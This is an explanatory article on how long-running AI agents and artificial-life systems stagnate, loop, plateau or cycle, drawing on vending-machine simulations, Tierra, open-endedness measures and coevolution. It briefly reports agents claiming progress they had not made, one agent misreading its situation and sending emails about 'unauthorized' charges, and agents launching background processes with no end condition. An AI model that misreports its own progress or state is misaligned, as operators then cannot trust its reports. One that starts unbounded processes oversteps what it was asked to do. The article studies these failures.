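# Preventing repetition and stagnation in long-running autonomous learning agents

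## What it means for a long-running agent to stagnate

A long-running agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes, acts and updates its memory or parameters over days or months, with little human direction. In 2026 most such agents consist of a large language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools, memory, prompts and stopping rules. An agent stagnates when it stays active but produces no new useful behaviour or results. Stagnation is obvious when the agent sends the same command over and over, but harder to spot when it keeps busy and writes confident notes about its progress.

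Anyone who leaves such an agent running has to ask whether it will drift into repetition if nobody steps in, and whether the usual cure, a reward or instruction that favours behaviour because it is new, brings dangers of its own. Both questions now concern ordinary consumers. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as always-on agents that keep working while the user is away, and *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that they reached subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026.

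### One day in the agent's cycle

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) puts language models in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products, and aims to maximize its final net assets (cash plus unexpired stock at cost price). Day 170 of a run with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 shows how the cycle works.

At the start of each day, the simulator delivers any orders that are due and charges rent. The agent then receives a short report on its cash, recent profit, stock and the state of each machine. On day 170, the agent could see 4,701 units in the warehouse and another order on the way. It decided to restock seven sites and issued 49 allocations, each sending some quantity of a product to a machine. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse had too little of the particular products the agent had picked, despite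 having plenty of stock in total. Checking the stock of each product would have shown the shortage. The agent ended the day and waited for the delivery. The simulator then calculated what customers had bought, charged for any site visits and moved on to day 171.

The agent can also rewrite a notebook during the day. The scaffold condenses the conversation history when it grows too long, but leaves the notebook intact.

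The agent observes, chooses, acts and records the result, then repeats the cycle. Each day's output shapes the next day's input, which makes the run different from 180 unrelated tasks. If the agent leaves a shelf empty today, it gets a poor sales figure tomorrow. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, made this feedback explicit by building an agent that starts each cycle with the model's final message from the previous one. Both good ideas and bad habits can build on themselves in such a system.

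### Two ways to learn

AutoVend's agents learn by changing their stored memory, which the model reads at the start of its next decision. The model itself stays the same. In ChatGPT's consumer version of this, which OpenAI calls "dreaming," a background process goes through past conversations and rewrites its stored memories about the user.

An agent can store skills as text in a file. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen copies of an agent called Eko on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with a body, some blocks to move around, two memory files and no assigned task. They then tested the agents on tasks such as building a tall tower. Deleting the memory entry that described a technique made the agent worse at the task that needed it, while deleting a false belief improved performance. The second result is more worrying for a long run because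 these agents rarely deleted anything they had written. One agent had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed on the ground. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and went on to discover that throwing the rock produced new blocks. It might have missed all of this if it had trusted its notes.

The other way to learn is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to any input. *DeLoop* (2026) does this to reduce repetition. It identifies places where an agent repeated an action and later found a way out in the same attempt, then trains the model to prefer the way out. Stopping the agent early or asking it to reflect leaves the weights unchanged, so the same tendency remains in the next run. Weight changes last longer but are harder to undo, because there is no line of text for an operator to delete.

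### Exploration and exploitation

Either kind of learning depends on what the agent tries. Exploitation means doing what has worked so far. Exploration means trying something with an uncertain result, in the hope of learning how to do better later.

The vending agent faces this choice with every order. It can reorder last month's sellers for a predictable profit, or it can spend shelf space and a 35-yuan site visit on something unknown. The simulator hides customer demand, and the agent has no sales records for products it has never stocked. Its accounts therefore show the costs of exploring immediately but never show the profit it missed by not exploring, which is a large part of why agents narrow the range of things they try.

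### Five kinds of stagnation

The simplest kind of stagnation is the exact loop, in which an agent repeats a short sequence of actions without progress. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted cases where an agent made the same tool call with the same arguments on three or more consecutive turns. In one example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal three times. Such loops appeared in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that the record of a failed call, even with a visible error message, makes small models more likely to write the same call again. The scaffold can also cause loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examined 6,549 agent projects and found loops without a reliable limit in 47 of them, including a planner that would keep asking the model for a plan until it got a valid one.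 These loops usually resulted in a large bill and a blocked service.

An agent cycles when it returns to earlier strategies after using others. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training to beat its own previous version. It moves from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, even though each new strategy beats the one before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a two-step version, in which an agent oscillates between two states, alongside simple repetition of the same call.

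AutoVend has a slower case that looks similar. On day 163, an agent running the model GLM-5.3-Flash tried to make four allocations of four units each when only three units were left. The simulator rejected the request, and the agent sent the three units to one site. On day 168, it attempted the same four impossible allocations and then made the same correction. The correction worked both times but did not last. Shi and colleagues offer these two occurrences, from a single run, as an illustration and make no claim about how common the pattern is. A detector that compares only neighbouring turns would miss it.

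An agent has plateaued when its best result stops improving for a long time or it stops producing new forms. In 13 of the 15 AutoVend runs, daily asset growth was lower late in the run than early on, and the Kimi K3 runs in particular made early gains and then stalled. Stock levels and conditions also changed over the period, so the slowdown alone does not prove that the agents had stopped learning. There is better evidence that Kimi still had room to improve, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of about 309,000 yuan in the same simulated world with the same tools, compared with Kimi's 92,000.

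Without a comparison like that, a plateau is ambiguous. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that designs and runs machine-learning experiments around the clock. In its best project, the agent improved the target measure by 52% over more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain in the first 50. The curve would look the same whether the agent ran out of ideas or there was little left to gain.

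An agent can also narrow onto one routine, known as exploration collapse, while its actions still look varied. Twelve of the thirteen Eko agents recorded a technique that combines jumping with moving. Agent 12 did not, and in thirty hours it never got onto a raised platform. It spent most of its time arranging blocks on the ground into a compass, a clock, a butterfly, and a sailboat. A check for repeated actions would not flag this, yet much of the island stayed out of its reach. In a commercial example, one Kimi agent placed an identical order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of those products had not sold at all in that period, and the agent bought 80 more units of one that already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

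False progress is activity that the agent, or whoever judges it, counts as improvement while the real outcome stays flat or gets worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest waste and the smallest pricing errors of any agent in AutoVend. But it also left machines completely empty on a quarter of site-days, which makes waste easier to avoid, and it finished with less than half the assets of a simple rule-based program. Several agents also improved on individual measures between the early and late periods while their overall growth fell. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, earned more gross profit, but extra warehouse and visit costs offset most of it.

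An agent's own report of its situation can be less accurate than any single measure. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent running the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it had closed its vending business. The business was still open and the $2 daily fee continued, so the agent sent emergency emails about "unauthorized" charges. An external evaluator, which reads the state of the world directly, would have checked the account balance and ignored the emails.

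### When repetition is not a failure

Repeating an action is a sign of stagnation only if another repetition could neither give the agent new information nor change anything. Zhang's research agent spends most of its day waiting for training runs to finish. Every 15 minutes, a small program checks that the training process is alive and the processor is busy, and reads the last 50 lines of the log. Over an eight-hour run, that makes about 32 nearly identical checks. A rule that flags three identical calls in a row would raise a false alarm within the first hour. The checks are useful because any of them could return a different result. The agent typing "HEAD NORTH", by contrast, was stagnating if nothing had changed since its last attempt.

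An agent that has finished its work should stop, but many scaffolds make this difficult. Eko's scaffold automatically prompted the model to continue whenever it paused. After one agent had built a spiral galaxy out of blocks, it wrote "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and answered the next several prompts with a single full stop. The scaffold gave the model no way to end the session, so it would be odd to blame the model for these replies, even though they look like a loop in a log.

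Missing stopping rules also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents with access to email, chat and files, and found that they readily answered harmless requests by starting background processes with no end condition. A sentence in the agent's instructions can be enough to prevent this. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to run experiments on its own, the text file that guided it specified how long each loop should run and when the agent should stop and report (Fortune, March 2026).

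Steady routine can even be the goal. Andon Labs installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". Petersson has an interest in saying so, but a shop can run well without doing anything surprising.

### Open-endedness, and who is watching

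Some agents, such as those that do research, need to keep producing new things. This property is called open-endedness, a term from artificial life, the field that tries to recreate life-like processes in software, machines and chemistry. Soros, Adams and colleagues collected several of the field's definitions in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024). One, from 1999, describes a system whose components keep evolving new forms instead of "grinding to a halt" at some optimal or stable position. They also noted that researchers have no agreed way to measure open-endedness.

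Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition precise enough to test. A system produces a sequence of outputs, and an observer tries to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing only the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

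- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). However much the observer has seen, something less predictable is always further ahead.
- Learnability: for every T, and every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history always makes a given output easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns that it is static and then has nothing more to learn. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary channels, it fails the learnability condition, since past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The learnability condition therefore keeps randomness from counting as invention.

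Both conditions depend on an observer, so the verdict can change with the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student finds the designs new and instructive, but a mouse cannot learn from them and a vastly superior alien finds nothing new in them. The observer also decides what counts by choosing which errors to measure. Someone who logs the figures that agent 12 laid out on its island would keep finding new ones, but would see no change in thirty hours if they logged the heights it reached instead.

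The definition allows a system to be its own observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that improved by playing against itself. The rules of Go determined who won each game, but an agent that grades its own notebook has no such independent check and may credit itself with progress it hasn't made.

The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be useful. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system free to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. Any verdict also applies only to the period that the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve an enormous range of simulated 3D tasks, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to the limits of its task space and the size of its neural network.

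## Why artificial-life systems stop producing new behaviour

AdA's new abilities levelled off after about a month of training. Artificial-life researchers had seen the same pattern in much simpler systems since the 1990s. Simulated evolution produces new forms rapidly at first, then slows down or keeps replacing one familiar form with another. These systems are small enough for researchers to log every birth and death, so they can test explanations for the slowdown that would be hard to test on a language model.

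### Tierra's early burst

The best-known example is Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) set aside computer memory for 60,000 machine instructions and loaded it with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself.

To reproduce, the program finds the markers at its own beginning and end and calculates its length. It requests a free block of memory of that length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and then divides. The copy gets its own simulated processor and starts the same routine. Tierra's operating system gives each program a short turn to run. Once the memory is about 80% full, the system starts killing programs from the top of a queue, which older or more error-prone programs tend to reach sooner. It also flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions, and makes copying errors at a higher rate. Ray never specified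 what made a program good. Selection happened only because programs that secured more processor time and memory left more descendants.

The ancestor's descendants filled Tierra's memory after about 400,000 instructions, and parasites typically appeared within a few million instructions. A single flipped bit can produce a parasite by turning the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But Tierra stops programs only from overwriting each other, not from running each other's code, so the offspring can use a neighbour's copying routine.

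Programs of 79 instructions then evolved some resistance to parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites evolved next. They took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats evolved to exploit the groups. Ray had not designed any of these behaviours, and he called the process open-ended evolution.

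Standish reported in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that both Tierra and Avida, a similar system, produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out. Standish also measured the complexity of Tierra's programs, roughly the number of instructions that affect how a program behaves towards others. Over a run of six billion instructions, program length rose from 80 to as much as 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, while a 397-instruction program from the second half of the run scored 34. Most of the added code made no difference to behaviour. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that real complexity might take more time to build up.

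### Counting innovations that last

Whether a system has stopped producing new behaviour depends on what counts as new. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) counted an innovation only if it persisted longer than chance would explain.

Their method starts by choosing the components to track, such as genotypes or families of species. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ(t), which goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. A component that has gone extinct no longer counts. Four statistics follow:

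- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0
- Total cumulative activity: A_cum(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)
- Mean cumulative activity: Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t)
- New activity: A_new(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), summed only over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁

A component between the limits a₀ and a₁ has lasted long enough that its survival is probably not luck, but is still young enough to count as new.

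Suppose a system has three species at step 10. Species A has existed since step 1, B since step 5 and C since step 9, so their counters are 10, 6 and 2. Diversity is 3, total activity is 18 and mean activity is 18/3 = 6. If the window runs from 5 to 7, only B's counter falls inside it, and new activity is 6/3 = 2.

Now suppose the same three species survive to step 20 and no others appear. The counters reach 20, 16 and 12. Mean activity rises to 16 even though the population hasn't changed, and new activity falls to zero. New activity would also be zero under constant turnover, with three new species replacing the old ones at every step and each counter standing at 1.

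Mean activity needs a correction because it rises even in a population that does nothing. Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside the real system. Births and deaths happen at the same moments in both, and mutation is equally frequent, but in the shadow individuals are chosen at random to reproduce or die, so any persistence is luck. If the shadow's three species had counters of 4, 3 and 2 at step 10, its mean activity would be 3 and its new activity zero. Subtracting these from the real run's values leaves a mean activity of 3 and a new activity of 2. Bedau and colleagues also used the shadow to help set the window, centring it on the counter value that was equally likely to come from either run.

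They then sorted systems into three classes by the long-run trend of the corrected statistics. Here, a statistic is "unbounded" if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
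| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's model of an ecosystem. Its agents are strings of letters that stand for resources, and they fight, trade and mate. An agent reproduces when it has gathered enough letters to copy its own string. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the frequency of interaction and a tax on resources across their whole workable range, and no setting produced class 3 dynamics. In the fossil record, by contrast, the number of families kept growing despite mass extinctions. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system existing at the time would show similar growth.

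The comparison is not quite even, because fossils have no shadow run. Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family that left fossils had already been shown to have adaptive value. Researchers also have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which makes diversity seem to grow faster than it did. Bedau and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it to future work.

### Systems that passed the test

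Channon reported in *Passing the ALife test* that a system called Geb had reached class 3. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid that holds up to 400 organisms, each with a small neural network that controls whether it moves, turns, mates or kills. Channon tracked parts of the genetic rules from which these networks grow. In a typical run of six million time steps, mean activity rose far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. The small world limited diversity, but Bedau and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that unbounded mean activity would also make total activity unbounded.

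Channon then found two faults in the test. Over a long run, the shadow drifts too far from the real population to be a fair comparison. And when diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out can push the mean up forever. The median would better represent typical components, but it no longer seemed to grow without limit once Channon corrected it with the original shadow.

A revised test of innovation reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps and corrected each component's counter separately. In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon found that Geb's median activity was unbounded under this test too. Even so, five of the twenty runs failed: three effectively went extinct, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon also admitted that it was impossible in practice to identify the new behaviours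 as they emerged.

Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), took the opposite approach and tried to pass a test for open-ended evolution with models too simple to be interesting. In one of them, Urmodel 3, parasites spread across a grid of hosts that never change. Parasites and hosts are strings of 32 bits, and a parasite does better the more of its bits match its host's. Diversity and mean activity kept growing for as long as the model ran, and new activity was positive, so Maley counted it as a pass. But he thought nobody would be satisfied with it as an open-ended system, because its niches came from outside and its products would never surprise anyone. He also counted Urmodel 4, in which the hosts evolved as well, as a pass.

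Channon rejects the claim that Urmodel 3 and Urmodel 4 passed the test. Urmodel 3 had less new activity than its shadow, although the gap was closing when the run stopped. Maley saw no reason why the curves would not eventually cross, but Channon found no grounds for expecting them to. Urmodel 4 had lower mean activity than its shadow. Maley also stopped the models before the grid filled up, arguing that life on Earth is still in its growth phase and that the models should be compared with it during theirs. The point about life on Earth is reasonable, but stopping early makes the test much easier to pass, and Maley accepted that many existing models would probably pass under those conditions.

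### Why one measure of novelty is not enough

Even if Channon is right about the Urmodels, each of the statistics can mislead when used alone. Echo's shadow often contained more genotypes than Echo itself, because selection removes weak variants and random killing does not. Counting distinct forms would therefore often have made the system without selection look more creative. Mean activity rises in a population that has stopped changing. New activity can miss real improvements if better ones quickly replace them. Maley ran into this problem with Urmodel 2, which gave an advantage to whichever species differed most from its neighbours. Diversity grew, but new activity fell towards zero, perhaps because constant pressure to be different left few forms in place long enough to be counted.

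The result also depends on what the observer tracks. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, point out that statistics can cover only the kinds of entity someone specified in advance, so a new kind may go unrecorded. They also describe a very simple system by Hintze that produces new entities forever, all statistically much the same.

Newer measures have not solved this. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) criticise activity statistics because the choice of components is arbitrary and the counter can miss a component's new function. Their own measure gives a high score to a system that repeatedly settles into different long-lasting cycles. It gives zero to a system that stays in one attractor (a pattern it never leaves) or produces endless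 novelty without recurrence. They present the measure as an indicator of one aspect of open-endedness, not as an assessment of a whole system.

A count of a long-running agent's distinct actions, files or ideas is therefore of little use by itself. The operator also needs to know whether the agent keeps using new ones, and whether they last longer than they would if the agent chose what to keep at random.

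### Competing explanations for the plateau

One explanation is that the system runs out of forms worth finding. Standish notes the common view that Tierra and Avida quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. An experiment with Avida gives this some support. Avida's programs do not interact directly, so in the basic version they differ only in how fast they reproduce. Complexity grew when researchers rewarded programs with extra processor time for completing a series of arithmetic tasks. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* objects that an imposed task heavily favours this result. The objection is fair but doesn't rule out the explanation, since it suggests that the researchers supplied the new possibilities themselves and that growth would last only as long as they kept doing so.

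Standish's Tierra programs seem to have run out of different ways to survive and reproduce, which are far fewer than the possible programs. The number of possible programs was certainly not the limit, since 80 Tierra instructions can be arranged in 32⁸⁰ ways and Standish's programs had room to grow far longer than that.

This suggests that organisms must create opportunities for one another. A tree gives insects somewhere to live, and the insects feed birds. Maley argues that in Tierra only the first parasites did anything like this. Most later innovations drove out the species before them, so the population kept changing without expanding. Ray's hyper-parasites, for example, wiped out the parasites they exploited.

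The artificial-life researchers Soros and Stanley made this one of four conditions that they proposed in 2014 as necessary for open-ended evolution:

- An individual must meet some non-trivial requirement before it can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new opportunities for others to meet that requirement.
- Individuals must themselves determine how and where they interact with the world.
- Nothing in the system should limit how large or complex individuals can become.

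*Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) identifies the condition about new opportunities as one of the two most important principles that earlier researchers proposed. If Maley is right, Tierra met this condition only briefly, when the first parasites appeared.

Tierra's rule against programs overwriting each other may have limited how much they could gain from one another. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) describes the rule as critical to Tierra's long runs. In Core War, an earlier system without it, programs could destroy each other. But the rule also leaves programs relatively isolated and restricts the kinds of interaction that can evolve.

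Others blame fixed selection rules. Ray argued that a simulation with a predefined measure of success is "dead ended", because its organisms cannot invent new ways to succeed. This may well be true of such simulations, but it cannot explain why Tierra, which had no predefined measure, also plateaued. Geb is better evidence for the idea, since all selection there comes from what other evolving organisms do. Channon also cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who tried to reach class 3 with deliberately simple systems and failed under the revised test. With simple measures of success, they found a trade-off between innovation and persistence. To get both, a system must keep requiring new solutions while the old ones remain useful. Rivals that constantly adapt to each other can create the need for new solutions, but they can also cycle through old strategies.

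The last explanation is that the worlds are too small and the runs too short. Geb could support only one or two species at a time, and Channon expects the extinctions to disappear in larger populations. Packard and colleagues report a later experiment in which Channon enlarged the world and raised the limit on neurons together, and the most complex individual in Geb became more complex. The growth was only logarithmic, so each doubling of these limits added roughly the same amount of complexity. More computing power would keep complexity growing, but each further gain would need much more of it than the last.

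These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't single out any one of them. The best-supported view is probably that a system plateaus when its inhabitants have used up the opportunities in their environment and do not create new ones, and that scale determines how long this takes.

### TerraLingua and the value of leaving things behind

*TerraLingua* (2026) tests part of this view with language models. Its agents live on a 50-by-50 grid, where they search for food, exchange messages, give or steal energy, and reproduce. Each run starts with 20 agents, all using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. An agent lives for at most 100 time steps and dies sooner if it runs out of energy. It can also write "artifacts", short texts that stay on the grid after its death and that later agents can read, edit or destroy. The model's weights never change, so the population can pass on what it learns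 only through artifacts and messages.

The researchers ran each of eight conditions five times, for up to 3,000 steps or until every agent had died. In the standard condition, food was scarce, agents saw only the current step plus a short private note from the previous one, and the prompt gave minimal guidance. The other conditions changed parts of this setup. *TerraLingua* gives these averages for six of them:

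| Condition | Length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents cannot read existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |

The creativity prompt had the largest effect. Agents wrote almost twice as much as in the standard condition, which raised the output the researchers counted, but they neglected food and hardly reproduced. As a result, the population died out and stopped producing anything after 108 steps on average, barely more than one lifetime.

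The condition with unreadable artifacts comes closest to testing whether agents need to build on each other's work. These populations survived the longest, perhaps because the agents had less to process. But their artifacts formed only shallow lineages, or chains of texts that build on each other, and scored lower for complexity (0.60, against 0.68 in the standard condition). Agents that could read earlier texts sometimes developed them extensively. In one standard run, a few greetings and offers to cooperate led to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a detailed plan that used other agents' maps of food.

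Novelty was higher with plentiful food, but accumulation, measured by the longest line of descent, was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every artifact for novelty against all earlier ones in the same run. With plentiful food, 1.06% of artifacts scored as highly novel, compared with 0.21% in the standard condition. The longest lineage averaged 102 steps of descent, compared with 175. Shorter runs may explain part of the difference, since they leave less time for long lineages and contain fewer earlier texts for a new one to resemble. Plentiful food was also combined with a longer view of the past, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of food.

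Most artifacts in every condition scored zero for novelty, and only 0.4% of those in the standard condition reached the medium range or higher. Some of the more elaborate artifacts also returned to earlier themes. Late in one run, an artifact contained an order for all agents to report to a particular square. Manifestos for freedom appeared over the next hundred steps, followed by a new artifact containing a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission.

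*TerraLingua* concludes that its system supports open-ended cultural evolution, but the runs were too short to establish this. The longest covered only 30 full lifetimes, and the average standard run ended well before that limit. Tierra also looked open-ended at first. The experiment better supports the narrower claims that language-model agents build more on earlier work when they can read it, and that asking them for more creativity can make them worse at staying alive.

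### From a population to a single agent

Like an evolving population, a single learning agent tries variations, keeps some of them and starts the next round from what it kept. Both can run out of things to find in a fixed environment. The idea behind activity statistics also applies to agents. Cloos and colleagues deleted individual notes from the Eko agents' memory and watched how performance changed, which tested whether each note was useful or had merely survived. An operator could also create a rough shadow by running a copy of the agent that keeps or discards its notes at random. If the real agent's notes stay in use no longer than the copy's, its memory is probably not accumulating anything of value.

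The analogy is weaker for recovering from mistakes. A population holds many variants at once, so a bad mutation usually dies with its carriers. A single agent has one memory, and a false belief in it can affect everything the agent does next. In one of Geb's failed runs, the population lost this protection. Only one species was left, and a harmful gene spread until its members did nothing but turn on the spot and try to kill. Channon found that a few organisms from any of the other runs quickly displaced them. A lone agent has no such rivals unless its operator keeps earlier or independent versions to restart from.

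Tierra produced new variations through random mutation, whereas a language model proposes actions that its training has made likely. This makes useful ideas much easier to find, but it also makes different agents more likely to propose the same ones. TerraLingua's agents were overwhelmingly cooperative in every condition, which the researchers attribute to how developers train such models.

Packard and colleagues also distinguish exploration in machine learning, which searches a space of fixed size, from evolution, which can enlarge the space. This was a fair description of machine learning in 2019, but it fits less well now that agents write programs and then use them as tools. Even so, TerraLingua's agents could write whatever they liked but could not change how food grew or how long they lived.

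A plateau is a failure for researchers who want a system that never stops producing new behaviour, but not for an operator whose vending machine already runs well.

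## Why competing learners go in circles

If a system plateaus because its environment runs out of challenges, one answer is to add opponents that are also learning. Biologists use the term coevolution for populations that evolve together, with the success of each depending on what the others do. When predators get faster, for example, only faster prey survive, and these are harder to catch. Self-play applies the same idea by training a model against copies of itself. Nobody has to design the exercises, and their difficulty should rise with the learner's skill.

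Competition can help learners improve. Cartlidge (2004) recounts in *Rules of Engagement* how Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The best network known for 16 items used 60 comparisons. Hillis first tested the evolving networks on random lists and got down to 64 comparisons. After a few generations, most of the lists were too easy to separate good networks from better ones. Hillis then let the lists evolve as well, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort, and got down to 61.

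### Four ways to stop progressing

Cartlidge describes four common failures, all of which arise because each competitor's score depends only on its current rivals.

Competitors cycle when they drop a strategy that no longer wins and return to it once their rivals have lost the ability to beat it. They disengage when one side wins every contest. All the losers then have the same score, as do all the winners, so selection no longer favors the better competitors on either side, and both sides drift at random.

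Over-specialised competitors exploit one weakness in their rivals and neglect everything else. Cartlidge imagines tennis players who face opponents with slow reactions. Hitting harder wins matches, so the players keep trading accuracy, agility and stamina for more power, until they can't cope with a good all-rounder.

Two sides can also settle into a truce, which Cartlidge calls mediocre stability. For example, if two populations of chess programs take turns playing white, and both throw every game they play as black, each side wins half its games without playing well. Copies of a language model left to talk to each other can also fall into a repetitive pattern, though usually no score rewards them for staying in it.

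### Rock-paper-scissors, step by step

Cycling is easiest to see when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. This relation is intransitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example.

The learner that trains to beat its own previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, each new strategy scores 1 against the one before, so after 300 rounds the learner has recorded 299 improvements in a row.

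We can test each strategy against a fixed panel of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player. Rock scores 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, paper scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and scissors scores −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so the learner's score against the panel never rises.

A population changes more gradually, because several strategies coexist and the more successful ones spread. The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, describes this process. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ that strategy's average score against the current population, and f̄ the average score of the whole population. Then:

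dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. Write R, P and S for the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average score is S − P. Paper scores R − S and scissors scores P − R. The population's average is zero, since every win is somebody else's loss. This gives:

- dR/dt = R(S − P)
- dP/dt = P(R − S)
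- dS/dt = S(P − R)

If half the population plays rock and a quarter each play paper and scissors, paper grows at a rate of 1/4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 1/16, scissors shrinks at the same rate, and rock holds steady for a moment. Rock begins to fall once paper outnumbers scissors, and scissors begins to recover once paper also outnumbers rock. The cycle continues in the same way.

The population eventually comes back to exactly where it started. To see why, take the product R × P × S. Its rate of change is RPS × [(S − P) + (R − S) + (P − R)], and the terms in the bracket cancel. The product therefore stays at its starting value, 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/32. An equal mix has a product of 1/27, so the population never reaches it. The product would be zero if any strategy died out, so none does. The mixes with a product of 1/32 form a closed loop around the equal mix, and the population goes round it forever.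 (The loop closes only because a win gains as much as a loss costs. If a win gained more, the path would spiral in towards the equal mix, and if it gained less, the path would spiral outwards.)

Averaged over a full cycle, each strategy makes up exactly one third of the population. An opponent drawn at random from the population's whole history is therefore equally likely to play any of the three moves, so switching strategy gains nothing against it. The best-known remedy for cycling, training against past opponents, is based on this idea.

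Real populations can cycle like this too. Cartlidge cites male side-blotched lizards, which have three mating strategies. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, and the number of males using each rose and fell over a six-year study.

### Robots that rediscover old tricks

Nolfi and Floreano, in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, found a similar cycle in simulated robots. A predator and a prey moved around a walled arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast, but could sense objects only within 3–4 centimetres and had blind spots towards the rear. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds; otherwise the prey scored 1. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution adjusted the network's connection strengths. Each population had 100 members, and the best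 20 left five mutated copies each. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time.

To measure progress, they ran a "master tournament", in which the best robot of each generation faced the best opponents of every generation. On average over the ten runs, the robots did not improve.

The predators and the prey each alternated between two kinds of strategy. Predators that chased could catch prey that waited by a wall, but prey that moved fast escaped them. Predators then switched to ambush, staying roughly where they were and striking when a prey came close, and the prey did best against this by keeping still again. In the best run, the prey began moving fast in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predators first adopted the ambush in generation 10, dropped it 28 generations later, and rediscovered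 it in generation 57.

Some prey circled while waiting and fled at speed when they sensed a predator. This compromise could work against both kinds of predator, but it didn't last because a specialist did better against whichever kind was common at the time.

The robots cycled even though each one faced the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The prey's fast strategy took about 40 generations to reappear, so a ten-generation memory was probably too short to help.

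### Beating current rivals is not the same as improving

In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon distinguish three kinds of progress. Competitors make local progress if they do better than their predecessors against current opponents, historical progress if they do better against past opponents, and global progress if they do better against all possible opponents. Selection rewards only local progress. The rock-paper-scissors learner makes local progress in every round but never makes historical or global progress.

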